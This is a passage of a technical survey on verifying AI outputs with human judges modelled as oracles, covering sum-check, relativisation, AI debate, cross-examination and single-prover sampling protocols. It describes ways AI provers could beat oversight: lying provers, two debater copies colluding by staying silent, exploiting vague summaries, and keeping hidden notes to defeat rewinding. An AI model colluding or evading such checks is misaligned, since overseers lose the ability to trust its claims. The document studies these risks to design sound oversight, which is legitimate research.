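Õ(a, b) = O(0,0)(1 − a)(1 − b) + O(0,1)(1 − a)b + O(1,0)a(1 − b) + O(1,1)ab

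At (10, 7), the four answers have weights 54, −63, −60 and 70. This lawyer says yes only to (1, 1), so the value is 70. A colleague who thinks a cap on liability is enough by itself would also say yes to (0, 1), making the value 70 − 63 = 7. Changing any one of the four answers changes the result, so a verifier that knows nothing else about the lawyer needs all four.

For questions of l bits, there are 2ˡ answers to collect. If l = 40 and each answer takes a minute, a lawyer working day and night would need about two million years. For 24,000-bit questions about a contract, the number of answers has 7,225 digits. A verifier would need only one multiplication if it knew that the lawyer was applying an AND rule, but knowing the rule means knowing the lawyer's internal wiring.

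The verifier can't get the number from the prover either. The prover that claims a count of 6 could say that the lawyer's value at (10, 7) is 43. The verifier would calculate 43 + 5 − 215, get 27 modulo 97, and accept. The verifier could demand a proof of the 43, since Õ(10, 7) is itself a weighted sum of the lawyer's answers, which another sum-check could test. But that sum-check would end with the verifier needing the lawyer's value at another random point.

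Hartmanis, Chang and colleagues, in *Relativization*, trace the problem to how much each step of a computation depends on. Each step of an ordinary Turing machine depends on a few symbols near its head, so a short formula can describe an entire run, and theorists can turn that formula into a polynomial. When a machine consults an oracle, its next step depends on a whole query at once, so a formula can no longer describe the run in small local pieces.

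### Oracles that defeat every single-prover protocol

Sum-check evaluates the judge at strange points, and theorists have proved that for some oracles no other protocol can avoid doing so. In *Are there interactive protocols for co-NP languages?*, Sipser and Fortnow (1988) constructed an oracle with which some co-NP problem has no interactive proof. Co-NP is the class of problems for which every "no" answer has a short proof. Deciding whether a contract is free of dangerous clauses is one such problem, because a single dangerous clause proves that it isn't.

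A sealed box has 40 switches and a lamp. The prover claims that the lamp never lights, and the verifier can try only 1,000 of the 1.1 trillion settings. Suppose the claim is true and an honest prover convinces the verifier with probability ⅔. At least one setting has less than a one-in-a-billion chance of being among those the verifier tries. If the box is rewired so that the lamp lights only at that setting, a lying prover can send the same messages that the honest prover would have sent for the original box. The verifier will notice the change only if it tries that setting, so it accepts the false claim almost two-thirds of the time.

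A box like this is built to fool one verifier. To fool all of them, a theorist lists the possible verifiers and adds an exception for each, using questions of different lengths so that the exceptions don't interfere.

In *The Role of Relativization in Complexity Theory*, Fortnow recalls that he and Sipser went on from this result to conjecture that some co-NP problems have no interactive proof even without an oracle. In 1989 Fortnow, Lund, Karloff and Nisan used arithmetisation to find interactive proofs for all co-NP problems. The oracle theorem is still correct, but it was a poor guide to problems whose formula everyone can read.

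### Random oracles

An oracle designed to make IP and PSPACE differ might be a rare exception. In *The Random Oracle Hypothesis is False*, Chang, Chor and colleagues (1992) therefore considered an oracle whose every answer comes from a coin toss, and proved that the two classes still differ with probability 1.

One example is the question of whether the oracle answers yes to an odd number of the questions of length n. A machine with little memory can decide this by going through all 2ⁿ questions and storing only whether the number of yes answers so far is odd or even. A verifier can ask only polynomially many of them. For a question q that it rarely asks, the possible oracles can be grouped in pairs that differ only in their answer to q. One oracle in each pair has an odd total and the other an even one. If the verifier accepts the odd one with probability above ⅔, as it should, the same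 prover strategy makes it accept the even one with probability above ⅓, which breaks soundness. The verifier therefore fails for at least one oracle in nearly every pair, and so for more than a third of all oracles.

Repeating the argument for longer and longer questions multiplies the bound by ⅔ each time. The share of oracles that the verifier handles correctly is therefore at most ⅔, then 4/9, then 8/27, and it shrinks to zero. Each verifier is a finite program, so there are only countably many of them, and the probability that at least one works for a random oracle is also zero.

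Knowing whether a lawyer gives an odd number of yeses has no practical use, but Chang and colleagues prove a similar result for co-NP, where the claims look more like those of oversight. They divide some of the questions into blocks and consider the claim that no block consists entirely of yeses. A single all-yes block would refute the claim, but a verifier that can ask only a few questions will probably miss it. They also extend the first result to several cooperating provers who cannot talk to each other. Without an oracle, such provers can establish every claim in NEXP, but with a random oracle there are some they can't.

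A single prover still has some use with an oracle. Chang and colleagues define a weaker kind of interactive proof, in which the verifier only has to accept true claims with probability above ½ and false ones with probability below ½, by any margin. Proofs of this kind cover all of PSPACE for every oracle. The prover states what the machine's memory contained halfway through the computation, and the verifier tosses a coin to decide which half to examine. They repeat this until one step is left, which the verifier checks, querying the oracle if necessary.

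If the claimed result is false, at least one half is false at every split, but the coin toss may select the other half. A computation of about a million steps takes 20 tosses, so the verifier has only about a one-in-a-million chance of catching a well-hidden lie. It would have to repeat the exchange about a million times to expose the lie, and with that much work it could run the whole computation itself. In a debate, the opponent chooses the half, and a good opponent can choose a false one every time.

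### Proofs that a verifier can check by reading a few bits

The PCP (probabilistically checkable proof) theorem, another central result in the field, has the same weakness. According to the theorem, a prover can encode the proof of any NP claim so that a verifier who reads a constant number of randomly chosen bits has a good chance of noticing an error. Brown-Cohen and colleagues mention versions that need only three bits. This would save almost all of the reading when checking a long contract.

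Fortnow constructs an oracle for which nothing like this is possible. The prover claims that the oracle answers yes to at least one question of n²ᵏ bits, but the verifier may read only about nᵏ bits of the proof. With n = 10 and k = 2, the question has 10,000 bits and the verifier may read about 100 bits of the proof, too few to learn which question to ask. Hartmanis and colleagues report that a version of the PCP theorem also fails for a random oracle with probability 1.

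The obstacle is that a lawyer needs to read a contract's clause to judge it, while three randomly chosen bits of the encoded contract are only enough to check an arithmetical relation between those bits.

IP = PSPACE and the PCP theorem do not hold for every oracle, but they can hold for particular ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that both are "actually false" when computations have access to an oracle. Chang and colleagues point out that IP and PSPACE are equal if the oracle solves the hardest problems in PSPACE. Fortnow proves that they are also equal for any oracle that supplies the values of its own polynomial extension, which means it can answer at points such as (10, 7) as well as at strings of 0s and 1s.

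### The relativisation heuristic

In June 2025 Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the original debate proposal, turned these results into a rule of thumb. Chen and colleagues quote it as the view of the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team: "in order to be relevant to AI safety, an interactive proof result must relativize". A result relativises if it remains true when every party has access to the same arbitrary oracle. Irving's reason is that safety protocols rely on human judges. Researchers can ask people questions, but they don't have a person's judgement written out as a Boolean circuit, and they can't evaluate it at the elements of a finite field.

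Irving calls the rule a heuristic, partly because he has no exact definition of a result that fails to relativise. He would welcome an application that broke it, since methods that don't relativise are often more powerful. He also considers relativising necessary but not sufficient. An oracle that all parties share can represent human intuition and its limits, but not an AI system's intuitions about things no person can judge.

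The rule also doesn't apply when no human judge is needed. Irving's example is *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, by Amit, Goldwasser, Paradise and Rothblum, who train models to give an answer and an interactive proof of it. According to Chen and colleagues, this work uses the usual definition of soundness but a weaker form of completeness, in which the model only has to succeed on average over the inputs it is likely to receive. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) describes the verifier as fixed and hand-crafted, so anyone can read it.

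For a simple example, suppose a model claims that the greatest common divisor of 1,147 and 899 is 31, and adds that 31 = 11 × 1,147 − 14 × 899. The verifier checks that 31 divides both numbers and that the equation holds. Any number that divides both 1,147 and 899 must then divide 31, so no larger common divisor exists. The verifier doesn't need to know how the model found the answer or consult a person.

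In the caffeine study, formal proofs of this kind could show that the average effect was calculated correctly from the 200 verdicts, but not that the judge would have given those verdicts.

### From random oracles to people

Chang and colleagues proved that single-prover protocols fail for random oracles. The heuristic goes beyond the theorems by extending that conclusion to human judges. A lawyer's answers aren't random, since she gives similar answers about similar clauses and can usually explain them. People are not a random sample of the possible oracles, so a proof that almost all oracles have some property doesn't establish that she has it.

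Complexity theorists were wary of such inferences long before anyone applied them to AI. Chang and colleagues concluded that random-oracle results don't reliably predict what happens without an oracle. Fortnow took the stronger view that a result about random oracles supports no conclusion beyond what would follow from a single oracle with the same property. A random oracle contains a great deal of information. The theorist chooses the problem afterwards to exploit it, as with the question about odd totals, but clients don't choose their questions that way.

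Hartmanis and colleagues also doubted that the comparison was fair, because a PSPACE machine can query the oracle exponentially many times, while each run of a verifier can query it only polynomially many times. The two classes may therefore differ because of unequal access to the oracle rather than computing power. This is a flaw for a theorist who wants to compare computing power, but it is close to the original problem in oversight, where a plan may require far more human judgement than people can provide.

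A gap this large is still unrealistic, because nobody would plan for a trillion human answers. *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM do not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2025) has a more relevant result, about computations of ordinary length. It considers short proofs that a verifier can check in much less time than the computation took, and that only have to resist cheating provers with limited computing power. It proves that no such proof system can cover all computations that query a random oracle. Intuitively, as Chen and colleagues explain, if the output depends on every one of the oracle's answers, the verifier has to check them all and so saves nothing.

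This intuition doesn't depend on coin tosses, and it supports the heuristic better than randomness does. Suppose two lawyers would give the same verdict on every passage of a 2,000-passage contract except passage 1,203, which only the stricter one finds dangerous. A prover claiming that the contract is safe can send the same messages whichever lawyer is the judge, so a verifier that works for the stricter lawyer has to ask about passage 1,203. The verifier can't know this in advance, and a few random spot checks would probably miss the passage. The argument requires only that both lawyers are possible, and lawyers often disagree about single clauses.

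Therefore, no theorem can guarantee efficient oversight with one prover without assuming something about the judge or the plan. Such a theorem would have to hold for both lawyers, every box and every sequence of coin tosses. This does not show that single-prover oversight fails for humans. To get a guarantee, researchers can either add a competing debater or state an assumption and defend it. Chen and colleagues do the latter, for example by assuming that a few wrong answers never change the plan's result.

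Assuming that the lawyer is consistent would be useful in a proof only if it let the verifier infer her other verdicts from the few it has queried. If she objects to passage 1,203, she would probably object to a paraphrase of it, but this helps only if the verifier already has reason to check that passage or the contract contains others like it.

In practice, this idea means training a neural network to imitate the lawyer. The network's computation is known arithmetic, so the methods that fail for her can be applied to it. *Agree on the Model, Verify the Inference* applies sum-check to a network one layer at a time, starting with a claim about the output and reducing it at each stage to a claim about the layer before. A single prover could use such a method to show that the imitation approves all 2,000 passages. This would not show that the lawyer would approve them, and a dishonest prover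 has an incentive to look for a passage on which the two disagree.

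## Two competing debaters with an oracle judge

A second AI system that wins when the first one loses removes the need to assume anything about how the judge thinks. Suppose a lawyer wants an indemnity clause that protects her client whatever happens. Debater A can draft 1,000 wordings and debater B can describe 1,000 events, so checking every combination would take a million judgements. In a debate, A commits to one wording, B replies with one event, and the lawyer makes a single judgement about whether that wording protects the client in that event.

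If some wording survives all 1,000 events, A wins by choosing it. If every wording fails in some event, B wins by naming an event that defeats A's choice. So as long as the honest debater can predict the lawyer's verdicts, the result matches what she would have concluded from all million combinations. A stricter lawyer may produce a different winner under the same rules. The lawyer judges only real clauses and real events, whereas sum-check needs her value at points such as (10, 7).

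### A quantified formula is already a game

In symbols, A claims that ∃x ∀y O(x, y) = 1. A longer debate adds more quantifiers:

∃x₁ ∀y₁ … ∃xₖ ∀yₖ V^O(x₁, y₁, …, xₖ, yₖ) = 1

A chooses each x and B chooses each y. V^O is the verifier's final check, which runs in polynomial time and may include questions to the judge. This is the formula game used to illustrate PSPACE, with a judge added at the end. Debates with polynomially many statements of polynomial length solve exactly the problems in PSPACE^O, which are those an algorithm can solve with polynomial memory and access to O.

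Debates can't solve anything outside PSPACE^O, because a machine with polynomial memory can work out who wins by trying the lines of play one at a time, as in any formula game. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues use this search in *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate* (2020) to explain why ordinary debate can't go beyond PSPACE. With an oracle, the machine queries O whenever the verifier would have, and the rest of the argument is unchanged.

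Debates also solve everything in PSPACE^O, because every problem in the class translates into a formula of this kind. *An Oracle with no UP-Complete Sets, but NP=PSPACE* (2024) states that this holds for any oracle. The translation repeatedly splits a run of the plan in half, as does the midpoint protocol below.

Neither half of the proof uses any property of O, so the result holds for every lawyer and every sequence of coin tosses. The result limits the length of the questions, though, because a question counts towards the plan's memory while the plan is writing it. Without that rule, a plan with little memory could write an exponentially long question that no verifier could read.

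### Colluding provers and competing provers

Irving, who proposed the relativisation heuristic, has compared the provers that each class requires with and without an oracle.

| Class | Without an oracle | With any oracle |
|---|---|---|
| PSPACE | One prover, who may be dishonest | Two competing provers |
| NEXP | Two provers, who may collude but cannot talk to each other | Two competing provers, with cross-examination |
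| RE | Two such provers who share entangled quantum bits | Two competing provers with pointers into a record of unlimited size |

A single prover is enough for PSPACE when the verifier has the formula, because the verifier can use algebra to check the prover's claims. This doesn't work when the judge is a human who can only be queried as an oracle, since there is no formula for the judge's answers. Debate instead relies on a second, competing prover to challenge false claims.

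The map with 2⁵⁰ regions illustrates the NEXP case. A claims that three colours are enough, but a complete colouring is far too long to read. Without an oracle, the verifier can question two separated provers about the same colouring and compare their answers. Spot checks would almost never find a single bad border among so many, so the theorem's proof rewrites the colouring as a polynomial, in which one error affects a large share of the values. As Guan and colleagues note, this theorem doesn't relativise.

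With competing provers, B looks for a bad border. It names two neighbouring regions, and the verifier asks one copy of A for the colour of the first and a fresh copy for the colour of the second. Neither copy knows which other region is in dispute, so its answer can depend only on the region in the question. A's answers therefore amount to one fixed colouring. If no valid colouring exists, this colouring has a bad border, and B wins by pointing to it. If A answers at random, B can ask several copies the same question and show the verifier two answers that disagree.

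This procedure, called cross-examination, still works if a lawyer decides which regions count as neighbours, because the verifier only has to ask her about the disputed pair. Hubinger's *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* gives NEXP as a lower bound on what cross-examination can handle, so it might also handle problems outside NEXP.

RE contains the problems for which a program can eventually confirm every "yes" answer, though it may run forever when the answer is "no". Irving doesn't regard this row as practical, since no computer has unlimited memory.

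Competing provers require a stronger assumption than the provers in the middle column. A single-prover proof is sound even if the prover lies, but a debate is sound only if B exposes A's lies. The verifier will accept a false claim if B misses the flaw or gains more from staying silent. Training has to ensure that B's interests are opposed to A's.

### Halving a plan until one step is left

The PSPACE theorem allows the debaters unlimited computation. The 2023 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues contains two protocols that need far less computation and assume a judge who always gives the same answer to the same question.

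For example, a plan might read a contract of 16 passages, keep a tally of the ones the judge finds dangerous, and approve the contract if the final tally is at most 2. The judge would find passages 4, 11 and 14 dangerous, so the true tally is 3, but A claims it is 2. In each round, A states the tally at the midpoint of the disputed stretch and B chooses which half to challenge.

| Round | Disputed passages | A's claim about the tally | A's midpoint | B challenges |
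|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–16 | Rises from 0 to 2 | 1 after passage 8 | 9–16 |
| 2 | 9–16 | Rises from 1 to 2 | 2 after passage 12 | 13–16 |
| 3 | 13–16 | Stays at 2 | 2 after passage 14 | 13–14 |
| 4 | 13–14 | Stays at 2 | 2 after passage 13 | 14 |

A has now committed to the claim that passage 14 is harmless. The verifier sends that passage to the judge, who finds it dangerous, and A loses.

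No other choice of midpoints would have let A win. As in the debate about counting primes, a false claim always has at least one false half, so B can keep challenging a false half until a single false step remains. If A's original claim is true, A can state the true midpoint every time, which leaves B no false half to challenge.

Each round halves the disputed stretch, so for a plan of 1,048,576 (2²⁰) steps, only a single step is in dispute after 20 rounds. In general, A states the plan's whole configuration at the midpoint (the contents of its memory, the position of the head and the current instruction). The verifier checks that each configuration has the right form and that the last two are one legal step apart.

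B can also make sure that the judge hears only questions the plan would really have asked. It compares A's midpoint with its own run of the plan. If the midpoint is false, B challenges the first half, and if it is true, B challenges the second. The disputed stretch then always starts from a configuration that the plan really reaches, as it does in the table. B needs only one run of the plan to do this. (The published instructions continue in the half that B did not challenge. This seems to be a slip, because the proof continues in the challenged half.)

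Theorem 5.1 of the paper gives the cost for a plan that takes T steps and uses S bits of memory:

- Each honest debater needs time O(T log T). This is one run of the plan, plus the work of keeping track of the head's position.
- The verifier needs time O(S log T), because it reads about log₂ T configurations of S bits each.
- The judge answers at most one question, and none if the disputed step is mechanical.

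The notation O(…) leaves out constant factors. If the plan's notes and its current question total 30,000 bits, the verifier in a 20-round debate reads about 600,000 bits, which is trivial for a computer.

For comparison, the verifier needs time proportional to S², up to logarithmic factors, in the best general single-prover protocol that Brown-Cohen and colleagues knew of. For the same plan, S² is 900 million. That protocol relies on the PCP theorem, so it doesn't work when the computation queries an oracle.

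Halving also completes the proof about PSPACE. A plan with S bits of memory has roughly 2ˢ possible configurations, and it would loop forever if it returned to one of them. A run that ends therefore takes at most about 2ˢ steps, and about S rounds of halving reduce it to a single step. The verifier has time for that many rounds, but the honest debaters may have to carry out as many as 2ˢ steps, so the debate is doubly efficient only if the number of steps, T, is polynomial.

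### When the notes are too long to read

The verifier has to read the plan's entire memory about log₂ T times. This is quick if the memory holds only a tally, but some plans keep every verdict and all the supporting passages until the end. S can then be almost as large as T, and reading the midpoints can take as long as following the plan.

If A may summarise its midpoints instead, it can exploit the vagueness of the summaries. Barnes and colleagues met this problem in experiments where people debated physics questions. In one question, an iceberg with an air bubble inside floats in a tub of water. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower, its displacement increases, and the water spills over. The debater could defend both of the last two claims only by changing what "the iceberg" meant. If the opponent denied that the displacement increases, it meant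 only the ice. If the opponent denied that the water spills over, it meant the ice together with the air.

Similarly, a vague description of the midpoint can fit an enormous number of configurations. Some follow from the start and others lead to the claimed end, even though none does both. Whichever half B challenges, A can interpret the description as a configuration that makes that half true.

Cross-examination prevents this by asking a copy of A from before the challenge whether "the iceberg" includes the air. The copy must answer without knowing which answer will be convenient, and B then challenges whichever claim the answer makes false. Barnes and colleagues reported that the method seemed promising in several of their practical examples.

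People can't be copied, so the researchers proposed teams of two. One member leaves the room, comes back later and answers from the notes taken up to the relevant point. This is much easier with language models because, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues note, one can query the same model with the later messages removed from its context.

Barnes and colleagues also had doubts about training. A debater should be unpredictable to its opponent but consistent with its own copies. They compared this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, in which all four players are copies of each other and teammates lose unless they make the same move. They suspected that the game has no equilibrium, meaning no pair of strategies where neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone. The honest strategy in the proofs still wins, but self-play might not settle on it.

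### One transcript and one alleged error

In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' second protocol, A writes out the whole transcript of the plan, one entry per step, instead of using midpoints. B gives the location of one entry it believes is wrong and of the earlier entries it depends on. The verifier reads only those entries and checks that one step. If the step is a query, the verifier puts it to the judge.

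In the caffeine study, A's transcript contains the 200 verdicts, the extracted data and every line of arithmetic. If B objects to a sum rather than a verdict, the verifier recalculates it without asking the judge. A transcript in which every entry follows from the ones it depends on is a correct run of the plan, so a false transcript must have at least one entry that doesn't. An honest B can find such an entry by running the plan itself.

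A must fix the transcript before B replies. For a million-step plan, A can save the transcript to a file. When the transcript is too long to store, as with the map, only independent copies can hold A to one version. The verifier must also know which earlier entries a step depends on, or a dishonest B could list the wrong ones. This is easy when the layout is fixed in advance, for example when the verdict on study 57 depends only on the text of study 57.

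Theorem 5.3 gives the cost for questions of l bits, and the table compares it with halving.

| | Midpoint protocol | Protocol with cross-examination |
|---|---|---|
| A writes | About log₂ T configurations | The whole transcript of T entries |
| B writes | One bit per round | One location and the entries it depends on |
| Honest debaters' time | O(T log T) | O(T log T) |
| Verifier's time | O(S log T) | O(l log T) |
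| Questions to the judge | At most one | At most one |

Since S no longer appears, the plan can keep any number of notes. An ordinary step depends on only a few entries, but a query depends on every bit of the question. With l = 24,000 and 2²⁰ steps, the verifier may have to handle 24,000 locations of 20 bits each, or 480,000 bits in total.

The number of questions stays constant because one false step is enough to refute a transcript, and each step contains at most one query. B would have about a million times as many steps to search in a plan with 2⁴⁰ steps as in one with 2²⁰, but the judge would still answer at most one question. The debaters do the extra work, predicting all the other verdicts themselves. A judge whose answers vary at random has to answer more than once, and neither protocol helps if no person can judge the disputed step.

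A small addition extends the protocol to NP^O, the class in which an AI system proposes a solution and argues for it. Debater A first writes down the witness w, such as a research plan with its justification. The two debaters then argue as before, this time over the instructions for checking w. The theorem guarantees efficient debate only once A has the witness, and finding it could take much longer than defending it. An honest A that knows of no acceptable plan loses, even if one exists.

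### What the second debater contributes

When B is honest, it follows a known, efficient procedure, so the verifier could in principle run that procedure itself, without an opponent. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026), which studies whether an AI system can prove a claim without revealing its evidence, observes that this turns a debate with an efficient honest opponent into a protocol with one prover.

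This doesn't contradict the finding that a single prover can't provide efficient oversight with an arbitrary oracle, because the verifier would also take over B's queries. In the caffeine study, a verifier in B's place would have to ask the judge about all 200 studies, and so would save nothing.

The verifier could instead use an AI system to predict the verdicts, but then it would have to trust the predictions. In a debate, B's predictions only determine which study the judge reads. If B wrongly predicts that the judge will reject study 57, she reads it, accepts it, and B loses. But if B misses a study she would reject, nobody sends it to her, and A's false verdict stands. An inaccurate B therefore does harm mostly by overlooking errors.

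Some experimental evidence suggests that having an opponent helps real judges too. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* reviews experiments that compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system or person argues for an answer that is wrong half the time. Both human and AI judges were less accurate with consultancy. In the experiments with human consultants, many errors arose because the consultant obscured relevant evidence that an opponent would have had a reason to point out.

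### A judge whose circuit everyone can read

A verifier can read far less if it knows the judge's circuit. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen et al., February 2026) defines the Debate Query Complexity of a function f as the smallest number of bits a verifier must read, from the input x and the transcript combined, to decide f(x) correctly after a debate. The debaters have unlimited computing power, and all parties know f.

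The method of pointing to one faulty gate, which requires the verifier to read log₂ m + 3 bits for a circuit with m gates, also works on the judge's own computation. Suppose two debaters have produced a long transcript, and the judge is a circuit with 2²⁰ gates that reads it and outputs the winner. Alice writes down the value of every gate, and Bob points to one he says is wrong. The verifier then settles the debate by reading 23 bits instead of running the circuit, and would read only one more bit if the circuit were twice as large.

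Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this to prove their main theorem, that O(log n) bits are enough for exactly the functions in PSPACE/poly. This class is PSPACE with advice, a fixed text of polynomial length that can be used for every input of a given size. Every problem in the class has a debate whose judge is a circuit of polynomial size, say nᵏ gates, so the bound of log₂(nᵏ) + 3 bits equals k log₂ n + 3, which is O(log n).

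Conversely, a verifier that reads a·log₂ n bits can reach at most about nᵃ different positions across all the values it might read. The debaters can leave out rounds it would never read, so the debate has polynomial length. A polynomial-size table listing every move the verifier might make then serves as the advice.

None of this works for an oracle, because it has no visible gates. Bob can't dispute anything smaller than a complete answer to a question, and checking that answer requires showing the question to the lawyer.

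### Bits and judgements

Counting bits is different from counting questions to a person. In October 2026, *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* again represented human judgement as an oracle, with the stated aim of making few queries to it. The requirements for a plan of 2²⁰ steps or a circuit of 2²⁰ gates differ as follows, with questions of 24,000 bits and a memory of 30,000 bits.

| Judge and protocol | Bits the verifier reads | Questions to a person |
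|---|---|---|
| Known circuit | 23 | None |
| Oracle, midpoint protocol | About 600,000 | At most one |
| Oracle, cross-examination with a fixed layout | About 24,000 | At most one |

The last two columns have no fixed conversion rate. A computer can read 600,000 bits in a fraction of a second, whereas an expert may need an hour to give the one-bit answer to "Does this study have a clear flaw?" If a known circuit reproduced her judgement, someone could run it instead of consulting her, and the debate would save computing time.

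*Debate is efficient with your time* nevertheless presents bits as a measure of human effort, because the verifier is meant to be a person. Anyone who knows what AND means could read 23 bits and check an AND gate in under a minute, without knowing anything about contracts or medicine. The result shows how little of a debate a person has to read when the task already has an exact definition, but not how much expert judgement is needed when the expert's verdicts define the right answer.

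Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues (1995) also counted the bits a verifier reads. They proved that every problem in PSPACE has a debate between two players that a verifier can judge by reading a constant number of randomly chosen bits of the debate. This is fewer than log₂ n, but it excludes bits of the input, which the verifier may read in full, whereas Debate Query Complexity counts those too. Drucker's *Efficient Probabilistically Checkable Debates* later shortened the debates with a construction that starts from circuits defining an ordinary debate, so it also needs the circuits' wiring to be known.

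### Are twenty bits enough for a million?

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' theorems don't support their conclusion that, for an input of a million bits, verification takes "only around 20 queries regardless of the computational complexity of the problem".

The number 20 comes from the lower bound. If a function depends on all n of its input bits, the verifier must be able to read any of them. The value of each bit it reads determines which of two positions it reads next, so with q reads it can reach at most 2^q − 1 positions. For a million bits, q must be at least 20. A verifier that tosses coins and may err a third of the time must still read at least log₂ n − 3 bits, or 17.

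Some functions come close to this minimum. Suppose a million passages are each marked 1 for safe or 0 for dangerous, and the claim is that all are safe. Bob writes the 20-bit number of a passage, and the verifier reads those 20 bits and the passage's mark, 21 bits in total.

The upper bound is log₂ m + 3, where m is the number of gates in a circuit for the function, or for the judge of a debate about it. Here the complexity of the problem does matter:

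| Gates in the circuit, for n = 1,000,000 | Bits that are enough |
|---|---|
| 5n | 26 |
| n² | 43 |
| n³ | 63 |
| n¹⁰ | 203 |

All four count as O(log n), because the notation hides the exponent as a constant factor.

Reading twenty-odd bits can't be enough to decide every function in PSPACE/poly. A verifier that reads 23 bits has about 8 million possible positions to specify, and a full description of it takes roughly 220 million bits. A function of only 40 of the million input bits can be written as a table with 2⁴⁰ entries, or about 1.1 trillion, and each pattern of 0s and 1s in the table gives a different function. Each verifier decides only one function, so there are far too few 23-bit verifiers to cover them all. Most of these functions need a verifier that reads more than 23 bits, although they have circuits of about n² gates.

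The claim might still be true for functions that a computer can calculate quickly from a short program, which may all need very few bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that if such a function needed log₂ n + 6 bits, every circuit for it would have at least 8n gates. The best lower bound anyone has proved for an explicit function of this kind is about 5n, so disproving the claim with such a function would be a breakthrough in circuit complexity.

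The exact number makes little practical difference, since even 203 bits is only about 25 characters of text. The restriction to judges with known circuits matters much more, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues list it among their open problems. Under the heading "Human value oracles", they ask how queries about human values would change the total number of queries a protocol needs. They also ask what happens when the verifier is a large language model or another opaque system whose structure the debaters can't exploit.

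The 2023 theorem on cross-examination gives a partial answer for a judge whose answers are fixed. One judgement is enough, but someone has to read the question it depends on. Reading a clause of 3,000 characters means reading 24,000 bits, while its location takes only 20 bits. The theorem doesn't settle whether a different protocol could replace one long question with several shorter ones, or when that would save the judge time.

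## Single-prover proofs when the judge's answers have structure

A debate can work for any judge, but only if one of the debaters is honest. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen et al., International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) instead uses a single prover, who may be dishonest, and makes an assumption about the plan or the judge.

### The case against relying on debate

Chen and colleagues object that debate needs two AI systems with the right incentives and the same computational abilities, one of which tells the truth. They worry most about the need for truthfulness, because it depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, which may be false in a particular setting.

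Doubly-efficient debate is a good answer to the objection about equal abilities, because an honest debater with limited time still beats an opponent with unlimited computing power, as long as the honest debater can predict the judge.

This answer doesn't help if both debaters lie. Two copies of one model might share a goal that the judge would reject, and one might then say nothing about the other's errors. The debate theorems give no guarantee in that case, whereas a single-prover protocol has to reject false claims from any prover it covers. Such a protocol needs an extra assumption, because none is efficient for every judge and every plan.

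### Plans that survive wrong answers

Suppose a company wants to know whether its chatbot is polite. The plan is to show the judge 10,000 replies, ask whether each is polite, and approve the chatbot if she says yes to more than 80%. She would say yes to 7,000, so the correct output is "no". A prover would have to misreport at least 1,001 of her verdicts to change the output to "yes".

Chen and colleagues call a plan ε-robust if its output stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the judge's answers are wrong. For these replies, the chatbot plan is 0.1-robust. A plan that rejects a contract for a single dangerous passage is not robust when the contract contains exactly one.

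If later questions depend on earlier answers, a wrong answer can change which questions come next. Under the definition, a later answer is then wrong only if the judge would answer the new question differently. In some long plans, a single false answer can therefore change the result. Suppose a plan's first question is whether a medicine is for adults or children, and the next 1,000 come from the matching checklist. A prover can lie on the first question, answer the other 1,000 truthfully, and reach the wrong result with one false answer in 1,001.

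### Commit to the answers, then check a sample

Once the prover has supplied an answer to every question, the plan no longer calls an oracle. It becomes an ordinary computation that everyone can read, so the proof methods that fail for a human judge work again. The verifier still has to find out whether the answers are really the judge's. The simplest protocol does this in five steps:

1. The prover runs the plan, predicts the judge's answers, and lists every question with its answer.
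2. It commits to the list with a hash function, which turns any text into a short code such that nobody can feasibly find two texts with the same code. The prover hashes each entry, then hashes the codes in pairs until one remains, and sends that code to the verifier.
3. Using a standard cryptographic protocol by Joe Kilian, it proves that it knows a list matching the code, and that the plan asks those questions and gives the claimed output with those answers.
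4. The verifier picks entries at random. The prover reveals them, along with the intermediate codes that link them to the one it sent.
5. The verifier puts the chosen questions to the judge and rejects the claim if any of her answers differs from the list.

A prover that lies about the chatbot has to commit to a list in which more than 10% of the answers are false. The protocol checks 2/ε entries, here 20, and misses every false answer about 12% of the time. With 132 checks, that chance falls below one in a million, and the same number would be enough for ten million replies. At a minute per reply, the judge works for a little over two hours instead of 167.

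In general, the judge answers O(1/ε) questions. The verifier's running time grows with the input length and with 1/ε, and the honest prover's running time is polynomial in the size of the plan. The guarantee covers only cheating provers that run in polynomial time, because a prover with unlimited computing power could find two lists with the same code.

### Versions without cryptography

Chen and colleagues also give protocols that work against provers with unlimited computing power. These protocols use interactive proofs of proximity, in which a verifier reads a few positions of a long string and, with high probability, rejects the string if it is far from every acceptable one. In this case, the string is the true list of questions and answers, and a list is acceptable if it leads the plan to the claimed output. When the claim is false and the plan is robust, the true list is far from every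 acceptable list.

The verifier doesn't have the true list, so it must ask the prover for the entries it needs. It checks the answers with the judge, but it also needs proof that those questions are part of the plan, or the prover could substitute more convenient ones. If the questions depend only on the input, an ordinary interactive proof provides that proof.

If later questions depend on earlier answers, a dishonest prover could use one set of early answers for one check and a slightly different set for the next. To prevent this, the protocol groups the questions into levels, each depending only on the levels before it, and requires the prover to start by sending a checksum of the answers at each level. The checksums are long enough that two different lists of answers can't have the same checksum if both are close to the same list. The prover then justifies its answers level by level,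 from the last to the first.

Guan and colleagues replace the commitment with rewinding. The verifier saves the AI system's state once the system has fixed its list, and restores that state before each request for an entry. The system doesn't remember the other requests, so it can't adapt its answer to them. This resembles cross-examination with copies of a debater, but doesn't need an opponent. The method fails if the system can store notes somewhere that the verifier doesn't rewind.

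The table compares the four protocols for a plan with N questions in k levels, an input of length n, and a circuit of depth D (the length of its longest chain of gates). It leaves out constant and logarithmic factors, as well as factors that depend on the length of the questions or the desired level of security.

| Method | Questions to the judge | Verifier's time | Honest prover's time | Cheating provers covered |
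|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of proximity, questions fixed in advance | 1/ε | εND + 1/ε + n | Polynomial | All |
| Proofs of proximity with checksums | k/ε | k(εND + 1/ε + n) | Polynomial | All |
| Hash commitment | 1/ε | 1/ε + n | Polynomial | Those running in polynomial time |
| Rewinding | 1/ε | 1/ε + n + length of output | Linear | All that the verifier can rewind |

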